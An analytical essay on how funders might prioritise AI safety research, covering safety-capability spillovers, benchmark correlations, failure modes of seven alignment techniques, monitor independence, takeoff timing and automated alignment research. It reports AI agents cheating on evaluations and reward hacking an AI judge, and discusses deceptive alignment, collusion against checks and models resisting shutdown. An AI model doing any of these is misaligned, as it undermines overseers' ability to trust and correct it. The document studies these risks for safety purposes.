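Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how much each safety method improves both a measure of safety and measures of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. They want safety research to improve the balance between the two, which they call a "safety-capabilities ratio", and preferably to leave general capability about the same. For example, researchers have made image classifiers better at detecting unusual inputs without making them much more accurate overall.

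They treat human feedback as a likely source of capability spillovers. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy users across many tasks can amount to making it more capable. To reduce these spillovers, they suggest training on more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge.

Reporting both results would help a funder, but ranking projects by their ratio would not, because the ratio, like RAW, does not show how much risk a project removes. Suppose one project cuts the audit's miss rate by 2% with no effect on capability, while another halves the miss rate and raises M from 0.2 to 0.22. The first has an infinite ratio but lowers total risk by only 0.0002, while the second lowers it by 0.0040. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to demonstrate a reduction in total risk, which is a better test.

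### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation in performance among 26 chat models, and compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlations can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

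| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
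| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF, because RLHF trains models to give the kind of answers that score well on it. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

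The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Two common scores for whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated very differently with accuracy itself. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% because its formula also rewards correct answers, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

These correlations come from comparing different models, so they do not directly measure spillovers, which are changes in capability caused by a particular piece of research. More capable models may score higher on TruthfulQA even if a method that raises a given model's score does not make that model more capable. Measuring a spillover would require testing the same model before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to hold the model constant, but thought researchers would ignore this norm once a benchmark became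 popular, because building a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score.

A high correlation is better evidence that a problem will shrink as models improve, whether or not anyone funds safety work on it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on problems that persist or grow. This advice is sensible, but a problem that shrinks with capability may not shrink fast enough. If the audit's miss rate were going to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 within five years anyway, research that achieved the same drop in one year would protect people during the other four.

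A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a useless benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden malicious behaviour planted during training. The correlations describe models available in 2024, and they advise checking them regularly because new training methods can change them.

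### When safety work speeds up capability research

Gan uses a simulation to estimate the possible effects of spillovers. In it, a regulator controls how an AI company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator must choose a fixed division before knowing how safety research works, and can reduce services to customers only up to a limit. In the cases with a spillover, each unit of computing power used for safety research advances capability as much as 0.2 units used for capability research.

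In the main example, the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5% at customers' expense. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.05% if safety work has no spillover into capability research, and to 58.68% if it does. The spillover cancels only about 4% of the benefit, partly because the additional safety work makes capability research only about 2% faster.

The spillover has a larger effect on the alternatives open to the regulator. When safety work also advances capability, customers get better models sooner, so they lose less under the same rule. A regulator who knew this could fit more safety research within the same limit. In the cases with a spillover, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best fixed rule a regulator could choose knowing how safety research worked. In the cases without a spillover,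 the chosen rule does as well as the informed choice.

Learning whether there is a spillover would therefore eliminate this gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points. Gan assumes that the answer is free and perfectly accurate, but also notes that safety and capability research are hard to tell apart. The value of 0.2 is also an assumption. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a technique like RLHF attracts new investment or starts a race, either of which could make the effect much larger.

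### Capability gains that help or would have come anyway

Greater capability can also make AI systems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a system with a better understanding of the world is less likely to cause harm by accident, and that one planning further ahead may avoid irreversible actions. Developers can use more capable systems to check others. If the research that halved A raised M to 0.31, but better AI monitors halved D to 0.05, total risk would be 0.0100, below the original 0.0138. But the benchmark on weapons knowledge shows that some dangers grow with capability, so a funder cannot assume the two effects balance.

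The result can depend even more on whether the capability gain would have happened anyway. Suppose the research halves A and M rises to 0.35. If the research caused the rise, the project is harmful because it raises total risk from 0.0138 to 0.0156. If M would have risen to 0.35 regardless, total risk without the research would have been 0.0242, and the project lowers it by 0.0086. This reduction is larger than it would have been with M at 0.2, because the better audit has more misaligned models to catch. The project is worthwhile on average if there is at least a 17% chance that the rise would have happened anyway.

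That calculation assumes that no one else would have improved the audit. In another exchange under Christiano's post, a critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, and if they would not have, it had done harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the critic, because RLHF's safety and commercial benefits came from the same technique, so a company that developed it for profit would have produced both.

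The argument that others would have found the capability gains anyway is more convincing for research whose safety benefit has little commercial value. Companies have strong reasons to seek capability gains, but much weaker reasons to build an audit that might stop a product release. Christiano thought the best argument against the impact of his work was that he could have waited. Most of the techniques he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected some to give interesting results with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need.

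## Seven alignment techniques and the value of combining them

Christiano hoped that human-feedback training would lead to more ambitious techniques, such as debate between AI systems. Whether debate is worth funding depends partly on what it would add to the techniques developers already use. FV and RAW cannot measure this because they score each event separately. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including Scientist AI, to see whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. They released the analysis in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026.

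They start from defence in depth, the idea of combining techniques so that one can work when others fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and any one is enough for safety, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. The International AI Safety Report (2025) also recommends layering techniques, on the grounds that every current one is flawed but several together can protect much better.

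### The techniques and their failure modes

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. RLHF uses people's judgments. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of these with the judgments of an AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a supervisor gives imperfect feedback to a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than the supervisor.

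Debate and iterated amplification are meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process.

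In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter those patterns to change the model's behaviour. The remaining technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed predictor without goals of its own.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

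- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay it.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable or improve very suddenly.
- Deceptive alignment: models learn early in their development to pretend to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat a technique that uses one system to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
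- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
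| RLAIF | Avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Weak-to-strong | Avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Debate | Unclear | Exposed | Avoids | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Representation engineering | Avoids | Avoids | Exposed | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Exposed |
| Scientist AI | Exposed | Unclear | Avoids | Unclear | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
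| Iterated amplification | Exposed | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Exposed |

These entries are Dung and Mai's judgments, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. "Exposed" means only that the technique might fail, so two techniques exposed to the same condition may still fail in different cases. For example, RLHF and RLAIF are both exposed when evaluation is hard, but human and AI evaluators may make different mistakes.

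The text of the paper contradicts the table in three places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but according to the text, AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The text lists capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks them with a question mark. The paper's discussion describes representation engineering as not prone to dangerous generalisation, but the table and the detailed analysis both list it as prone. The detailed analysis seems more reliable here because it gives a reason: training a model against internal signs of deception may teach it to deceive better.

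### What each technique adds

A funder could rank the techniques by how many failure modes they avoid. RLHF avoids two and debate clearly avoids only one, so RLHF would rank higher. The order changes if developers already use representation engineering, as the next table shows.

| Technique added to representation engineering | Failure modes it avoids alone | Newly covered | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
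| RLHF | 2 | None | Deceptive alignment, dangerous generalisation |
| RLAIF or weak-to-strong | 1 | None | Deceptive alignment, dangerous generalisation |
| Debate | 1, and 1 unclear | Deceptive alignment | Dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | 5 | Deceptive alignment | Dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | 4, and 2 unclear | Deceptive alignment, dangerous generalisation | None |

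Adding RLHF to representation engineering gains nothing, because representation engineering already avoids both the safety tax and collusion. Adding debate covers deceptive alignment, which leaves the pair exposed only to dangerous generalisation. Iterated amplification avoids five failure modes by itself but adds no more to representation engineering than debate does, and it adds nothing if the text correctly describes it as exposed to deception.

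Dung and Mai single out debate and representation engineering as a promising pair, but they score the conditions one at a time, and two conditions together can defeat both techniques. If a model is deceptive and also colludes with its opponent in the debate, the deception may defeat representation engineering and the collusion may defeat debate. Deceptive alignment combined with capability jumps, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation can also defeat both. In fault-tree terms, the pair of techniques has five minimal cut sets, which are dangerous generalisation alone and these four combinations.

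Suppose that each condition has an independent 20% chance of occurring and always defeats the techniques exposed to it, and that debate is affordable. Representation engineering alone then has a 36% chance of failing. Adding RLHF doesn't change this, while adding debate lowers it to 29%. If every deceptive model would also collude, debate would add nothing. A deceptive model has an obvious reason to collude, so the benefit of adding debate to representation engineering depends heavily on whether the debaters can coordinate.

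### Joint importance

Reliability engineers use joint reliability importance to measure how two parts of a system interact. Hong and Lie (1993) introduced it in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network* for pairs of links in a network where links fail independently. Armstrong (1995) showed in *Joint reliability-importance of components* that similar results hold when failures are dependent, as they may well be for alignment techniques.

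Applied to risk, the joint importance of two events is the second derivative of total risk with respect to their probabilities. It is the rate at which one event's Birnbaum importance changes as the other's probability changes. If the events are independent, an analyst can calculate it by making each event certain (1) or impossible (0):

J = R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

For the audit (A) and the monitoring (D) in the four-event model, this gives:

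J = 0.2 − 0.004 − 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.196

If research lowers one probability by a and the other by b, and their Birnbaum importances are B₁ and B₂, the total reduction in risk is:

B₁ × a + B₂ × b − J × a × b

If research halves both A and D, the last term is 0.196 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00245. The joint reduction is 0.00735, less than the 0.0098 from adding the two separate reductions, so the audit and the monitoring are partial substitutes. This is the same interaction as before.

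The audit and internal use (E) are on different routes to harm, and their joint importance is −0.02. Halving both removes 0.00685, slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.0068. The extra gain comes from the rare cases in which both routes would have failed.

| Pair | Joint importance | Sum of separate reductions from halving | Reduction from halving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and A | 0.098 | 0.01180 | 0.00935 |
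| M and D | 0.49 | 0.01180 | 0.00935 |
| M and E | 0.95 | 0.00880 | 0.00785 |
| A and D | 0.196 | 0.00980 | 0.00735 |
| A and E | −0.02 | 0.00680 | 0.00685 |
| D and E | −0.1 | 0.00680 | 0.00685 |

Most of the engineering literature measures the probability that a system works, so its signs are reversed. *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* calls two components substitutes if their joint reliability importance is zero or negative, and complements if it is zero or positive. Hong, Koo and Lie, in *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems*, use the sign to identify the type of interaction and the size to identify its degree. For a funder, the size is misleading until it is multiplied by the changes research could make. M and E have by far the largest joint importance, but they lose less from overlap than M and A do, because E can fall by only 2 percentage points.

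Research may also affect a whole branch of a fault tree. Hong, Koo and Lie derive a formula for pairs of branches in *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events*. Pairs of branches are more complicated because the same basic event can appear in both, as misalignment does in the two routes of the four-event model. Chacko (2021) proposes joint versions of FV and the two worths in *On Joint Importance Measures for Multistate Reliability Systems*. These measures still describe pairs of components rather than pairs of research projects.

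### When one project needs another

Two research directions are substitutes if success in one reduces the value of the other, and independent if their benefits add up. A and E are complements by the sign of their joint importance, but the extra 0.00005 is too small to affect a funding decision, so research on them is practically independent. Two directions are complements in a stronger sense if one has no effect until the other succeeds.

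Safety researchers often use "complementary" differently from its reliability sense. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI (2026)*, a survey, calls layers of protection complementary because each covers failures that others miss. Dung and Mai call debate and representation engineering complementary for the same reason. In the reliability sense, two layers on the same route are still substitutes, even if both are worth having.

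An interpretability tool, which helps people understand what happens inside a model, may be a complement in the stronger sense. Suppose a tool can reveal hidden aims, but only if auditors change their procedures to use it. Together, the tool and the new procedures would lower the audit's miss rate from 0.5 to 0.2 and remove 0.0059 of risk. Neither would reduce risk alone, so a funder who evaluated the two projects separately would reject both.

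The fault tree does not show this dependence because it describes how failures combine to cause harm, not how research results combine to prevent failures. It has one event for the audit, whose probability is the present miss rate. An analyst could add two events, "no tool" and "no procedures for using it", each with a probability of 1. Each would have an FV of 0, because eliminating it would leave the other in place, and a RAW of 1, because its probability is already 1. Their joint importance would be −0.0059, which reveals the dependence, but only to an analyst who already knew enough to add the two events.

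*AuditBench (2026)*, a test of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, found a "tool-to-agent gap" of this kind. One tool prompted the model to continue a piece of text. When software generated varied inputs for the tool, it reliably exposed certain hidden behaviours, but AI agents using the tool on their own found them in only about 15% of runs. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool, the agents never used it. Some tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read summaries from another testing tool examined the model only about a third as often as agents that had no summaries.

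Human auditors may use such tools better than these agents did, but the gap is still a good reason to test a tool with the auditors who would use it. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* measures interpretability tools by how much they improve an AI agent's performance over the same agent without them. It also warns that results from behaviours implanted by narrow training may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

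### Testing the advice to favour uncorrelated failures

Dung and Mai recommend often prioritizing techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that fail less often. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, although it covers checks on AI agents' actions rather than training techniques. In its test, one set of fixed rules and four language-model judges assessed 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

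Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their errors had been independent, only 1.1% would have. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between the judges came from similar reasoning and how much from some actions being hard to assess.

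A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Additional rules lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A much cruder blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that such groups had missed. Across the four possible groups of three judges, the main rules added 86 catches, while a fourth judge added 22. If sending an action to a human for review counts as a catch, the main rules added 31 and a fourth judge added 21.

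To apply these results to the monitoring in the four-event model, suppose a second monitor of the same kind misses about half of the acts that the first one misses, as the second judge did. The combined miss rate falls from 10% to about 4.9%, which removes 0.0050 of risk. An independent monitor with a 10% miss rate would lower the combined rate to 1% and remove 0.0088. Even an independent monitor that missed 49% of harmful acts by itself would reduce risk as much as the second monitor of the same kind.

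This strongly supports the advice when failures are not strategic. But nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the checks, and the rules missed 52.9% on a set of actions from an unfamiliar domain. Independence may also decline as AI improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* cites evidence that errors become more correlated across many pairs of models as capability rises. That would weaken combinations of techniques that rely on AI evaluators.

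The advice also requires that developers can combine the techniques. Dung and Mai consider RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering largely compatible with each other and with present training methods. Yet all four together leave deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization uncovered, and representation engineering alone leaves only the same two gaps. The techniques that would add the most are the hardest to combine with the others, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its capabilities and alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs new training methods.

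Dung and Mai wrote that nobody had demonstrated debate in a state-of-the-art model, but it has since become easier to combine with other techniques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. Adding the critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer.

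The experiment is good evidence that debate can be part of modern training, but it does not test the table's claim that debate avoids deceptive alignment. Criticisms also had to be limited in length, because the critic otherwise learned to win almost every time by writing more. And the judge was an AI model, which makes debate cheaper but may make it less effective. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* reports this difference between human and AI judges. Any credit debate gets for exposing deception may therefore not apply to debate with an AI judge.

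Other techniques may be easier to add. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* found that inserting synthetic text into a model's initial training data improved alignment and complemented later training, with little effect on general capabilities.

Defence in depth also assumes that one working technique is enough. This is plausible for a guardrail, which can block a harmful act whatever went wrong in training. It is less clear for debate and representation engineering, which both change the model. If debate makes a model's answers honest but leaves other harmful tendencies in place, both techniques must work for the model to be safe. With independent failure rates of 10% each, the overall chance of failure is 1% if either technique is enough and 19% if both are necessary.

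A technique can also appear to work when it does not. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* tested three common ways of preventing or reducing emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. After any of the three, a model could look safe in standard tests but still misbehave in response to particular cues. That paper did not test representation engineering, for which the evidence is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* describes earlier work in which changing one internal feature increased or suppressed the misbehaviour, but also notes that steering against a trait at a single layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it.

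A technique that developers cannot combine with the others may still be valuable as a replacement. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case, for example, current training starts to produce models that resist being shut down. A reserve method is only useful if researchers can finish it and developers can switch to it before the existing models cause serious harm.

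## Safety research during an AI takeoff and when its results arrive

Any research result, not only a reserve method, can arrive too late to reduce risk. Timing would matter most in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems do much of the AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The economist Li Gan studied capability spillover with a simulation set in such a period.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

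In the main scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months, from the "Automated Coder" to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI coding tools. At "full speed", the company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

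The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year. Over that year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A slower company therefore spends more months exposed to state hazard, while its step hazard stays the same. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both:

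Hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

Each month of safety research at full speed removes about 8.3% of all later hazard, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper. Half of this progress needs no computing power set aside for safety, because the company also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety, so quadrupling that share only doubles this half.

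The regulator can give up to 11.5% of customers' services during the takeoff to get more safety research. The next table compares two ways of using that allowance, in the main scenario and in a milder one with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

| Spending on safety | Safety's share of computing power | Catastrophe, main scenario | Catastrophe, milder scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
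| Constant increase | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Most of the increase early | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Both plans cost customers the same, and neither delays capability gains. A simpler plan that cuts the safety share once, from 26% to 5%, does almost as well as the best one, at 52%.

### Why early spending protects more

Safety knowledge lowers only the hazard that is still ahead, so a result is worth less the later it arrives. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability. On Gan's formulas, the company covers the first half in about 15 months and the second in only three. A result that arrives in month 15 therefore still applies to three quarters of the hazard, but one that arrives three months later applies to none.

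For most of the takeoff, the stronger reason to do safety research early is that customers lose less when computing power is taken from them. By month 15 the company has almost six times as much computing power as at the start, and its models are better, so customers lose about four times as much from each percentage point taken. That percentage point produces no more safety knowledge than it did at first, because learning in the takeoff model depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. This assumption is debatable, since the same share would run far more experiments in month 15. If the part of safety research that uses computing power became more productive with the square root of the total, growth in computing power would no longer favour early research, but the shrinking hazard and the improving models still would.

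The percentages need a good deal of caution because Gan's paper is a single-author preprint whose main inputs are scenario judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan describes the results as what those judgments imply, not as estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from a judgment that stronger safety requirements would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40%, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Under that assumption, the best plan leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. It would leave 58% if the pause lowered the probability only to 50%, and 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

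Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a highly capable AI still under control helps align its successors. In a test where the danger continues, the constant plan leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. Early spending helps much more in a longer takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 36 months and still carried a 75% risk at full speed, early spending would lower the risk to 25%, because the extra safety research would have twice as long to accumulate.

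### Rankings at a higher capability level

Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a single stock, so it cannot show which research direction to fund. The four-event model does distinguish between directions, but its probabilities describe the first systems and may be wrong for the later ones that account for most of the hazard.

Suppose that more capable AI models are better at evading safeguards. The audit now misses 90% of misaligned models (A), monitoring misses 60% of harmful acts (D), and the probability of harm in internal use (E) is 10%. The probability of misalignment (M) stays at 20%. Total risk is then:

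R = 0.2 × (1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.1)) = 0.117

This is more than eight times the original 0.0138. The measures change as follows:

| Event | Probability, now and later | FV, now and later | RAW, now and later | Birnbaum, now and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0.069, 0.586 |
| A, audit misses | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.71, 0.83 | 1.7, 1.1 | 0.020, 0.108 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.71, 0.83 | 7.4, 1.6 | 0.098, 0.162 |
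| E, harm in internal use | 0.02, 0.1 | 0.28, 0.08 | 14.5, 1.7 | 0.190, 0.092 |

E falls from first to last in Birnbaum importance. A misaligned model now has a 54% chance of causing harm through deployment, so making harm in internal use certain would add much less risk than before. M rises from third to first because the safeguards rarely stop a misaligned model.

M also rises from third place to first in the RAW ranking. Its RAW is 5 at both levels, but the other three values fall because the safeguards now work much less well. The FV ranking does not change.

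A funder who used today's Birnbaum importance to choose between equal absolute cuts would put E first, but E is the least useful target for the later systems. Equal percentage cuts also have very different effects at the two levels. Halving E lowers risk by 0.0019 now and 0.0046 later, while halving A lowers it by 0.0049 now and 0.0486 later.

Those later figures assume that the research still works. An audit method that halves the miss rate for today's models might fail completely when models arrive that understand audits better. Some of Gan's test cases allow for this by letting safety knowledge lose value as capability rises.

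### The delay between funding and use

Researchers have to be hired, run experiments and persuade developers to adopt the results, all while AI systems keep changing. A research direction can reduce risk only at the capability levels that are still ahead when its result comes into use. Its value is therefore a sum over capability levels:

Value = sum of (risk at each level × share of that risk still ahead × share the result would remove)

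For example, suppose AI development passes through the two levels above and one between them. At the middle level, A is 0.7, D is 0.3, E is 0.05 and total risk is 0.050. Each level lasts a year, its risk is spread evenly over the year, and the danger ends after the third level. A funder can afford one of two projects. Better monitoring would be in use by month 6 and would cut D by 30%. A new training method would be in use by month 30 and would cut M by 60%.

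| Reduction in risk | Better monitoring, month 6 | New training method, month 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First level, if in use throughout | 0.0029 | 0.0083 |
| Middle level, if in use throughout | 0.0120 | 0.0299 |
| Highest level, if in use throughout | 0.0292 | 0.0703 |
| Total if each level lasts one year | 0.0426 | 0.0352 |
| Total if each level lasts two years | 0.0433 | 0.0928 |

The training method would remove more than twice as much risk as the monitoring project at every level. But if each level lasts a year, the method arrives halfway through the last one, too late to reduce any of the risk before then. The monitoring project is the better choice, even though M ranks first at the highest level by FV, RAW and Birnbaum importance.

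If each level lasts two years, the training method arrives a quarter of the way through the middle level and is worth more than twice as much as the monitoring. This calculation assumes that the risk at each level doesn't depend on how long the level lasts. If longer use also added state hazard in the same proportion at every level, both totals would rise by that proportion and their order would not change. Adding the benefits across levels slightly overstates both totals, because a catastrophe at one level would leave nothing to prevent at the next.

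A six-month delay would make the training method worthless on the shorter timeline but reduce its value by only 8% on the longer one. A funder unsure which timeline is right should choose the training method unless the shorter timeline has a probability above about 87%. That threshold assumes both projects are certain to succeed. If the training method alone had only an even chance, the threshold would fall to about 11%. The chance of success therefore deserves as much attention here as the forecast of AI progress.

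### Whether to work early or wait

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work at an affordable cost. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, which is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously.

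In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered how such dates should affect when work is done. His main reason to wait is "nearsightedness": the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who starts work now may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. Better tools may also make the same work easier later.

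Ord gives several reasons to start some kinds of work early:

- Course setting: changing a mistaken direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations can use a lasting new skill for longer if they acquire it early.
- Growth: early work can bring in money and people, who then do more work. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of later work.
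- Serial depth: some research has many stages that nobody can do in parallel.

He was least sure about the last of these. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as the same work later. He accepted some early research on specific dangers, for example to check whether they were credible or to attract academics to the subject. A reader replied that concrete research also teaches things that planning cannot, and that a movement needs real work to attract people who want to do it.

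Ord's advice depended on having decades to spare. He cited a survey in which AI experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. If the danger arrives in 2027 instead, researchers can already study systems quite similar to the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. Growing the research community also has less time to help, since a community that grows by 20% a year takes almost four years to double. Serial depth matters more, because a project with four consecutive six-month stages cannot finish within 18 months, whatever its budget.

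If the danger is more likely to arrive around 2050, Ord's original reasoning still largely applies. Christiano's experience with techniques that had to wait for later models also supports that reasoning.

### Leaving research to AI systems

One kind of better tool is an AI system that can do alignment research itself. If such systems will soon work faster and more cheaply than people, a funder might save money to spend on them later. In Gan's model, this corresponds to safety research becoming more productive as capability rises. The best plan could shift safety spending, relative to spending on customers, towards the end of the takeoff only if that productivity more than roughly tripled over the takeoff.

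In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents can already do such research. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, obeying harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, shared their results and tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

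Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, to check whether improvements also appeared on tests the agents had not worked on.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations. The improvements were often far from complete. In two sycophancy runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

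For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human proposal did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding training, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

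Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and they may not have been the strongest in the field. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor that catches careless cheating may miss a more determined attempt.

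In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is encouraging for developers who want to use one generation of AI to align the next, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to reduce.

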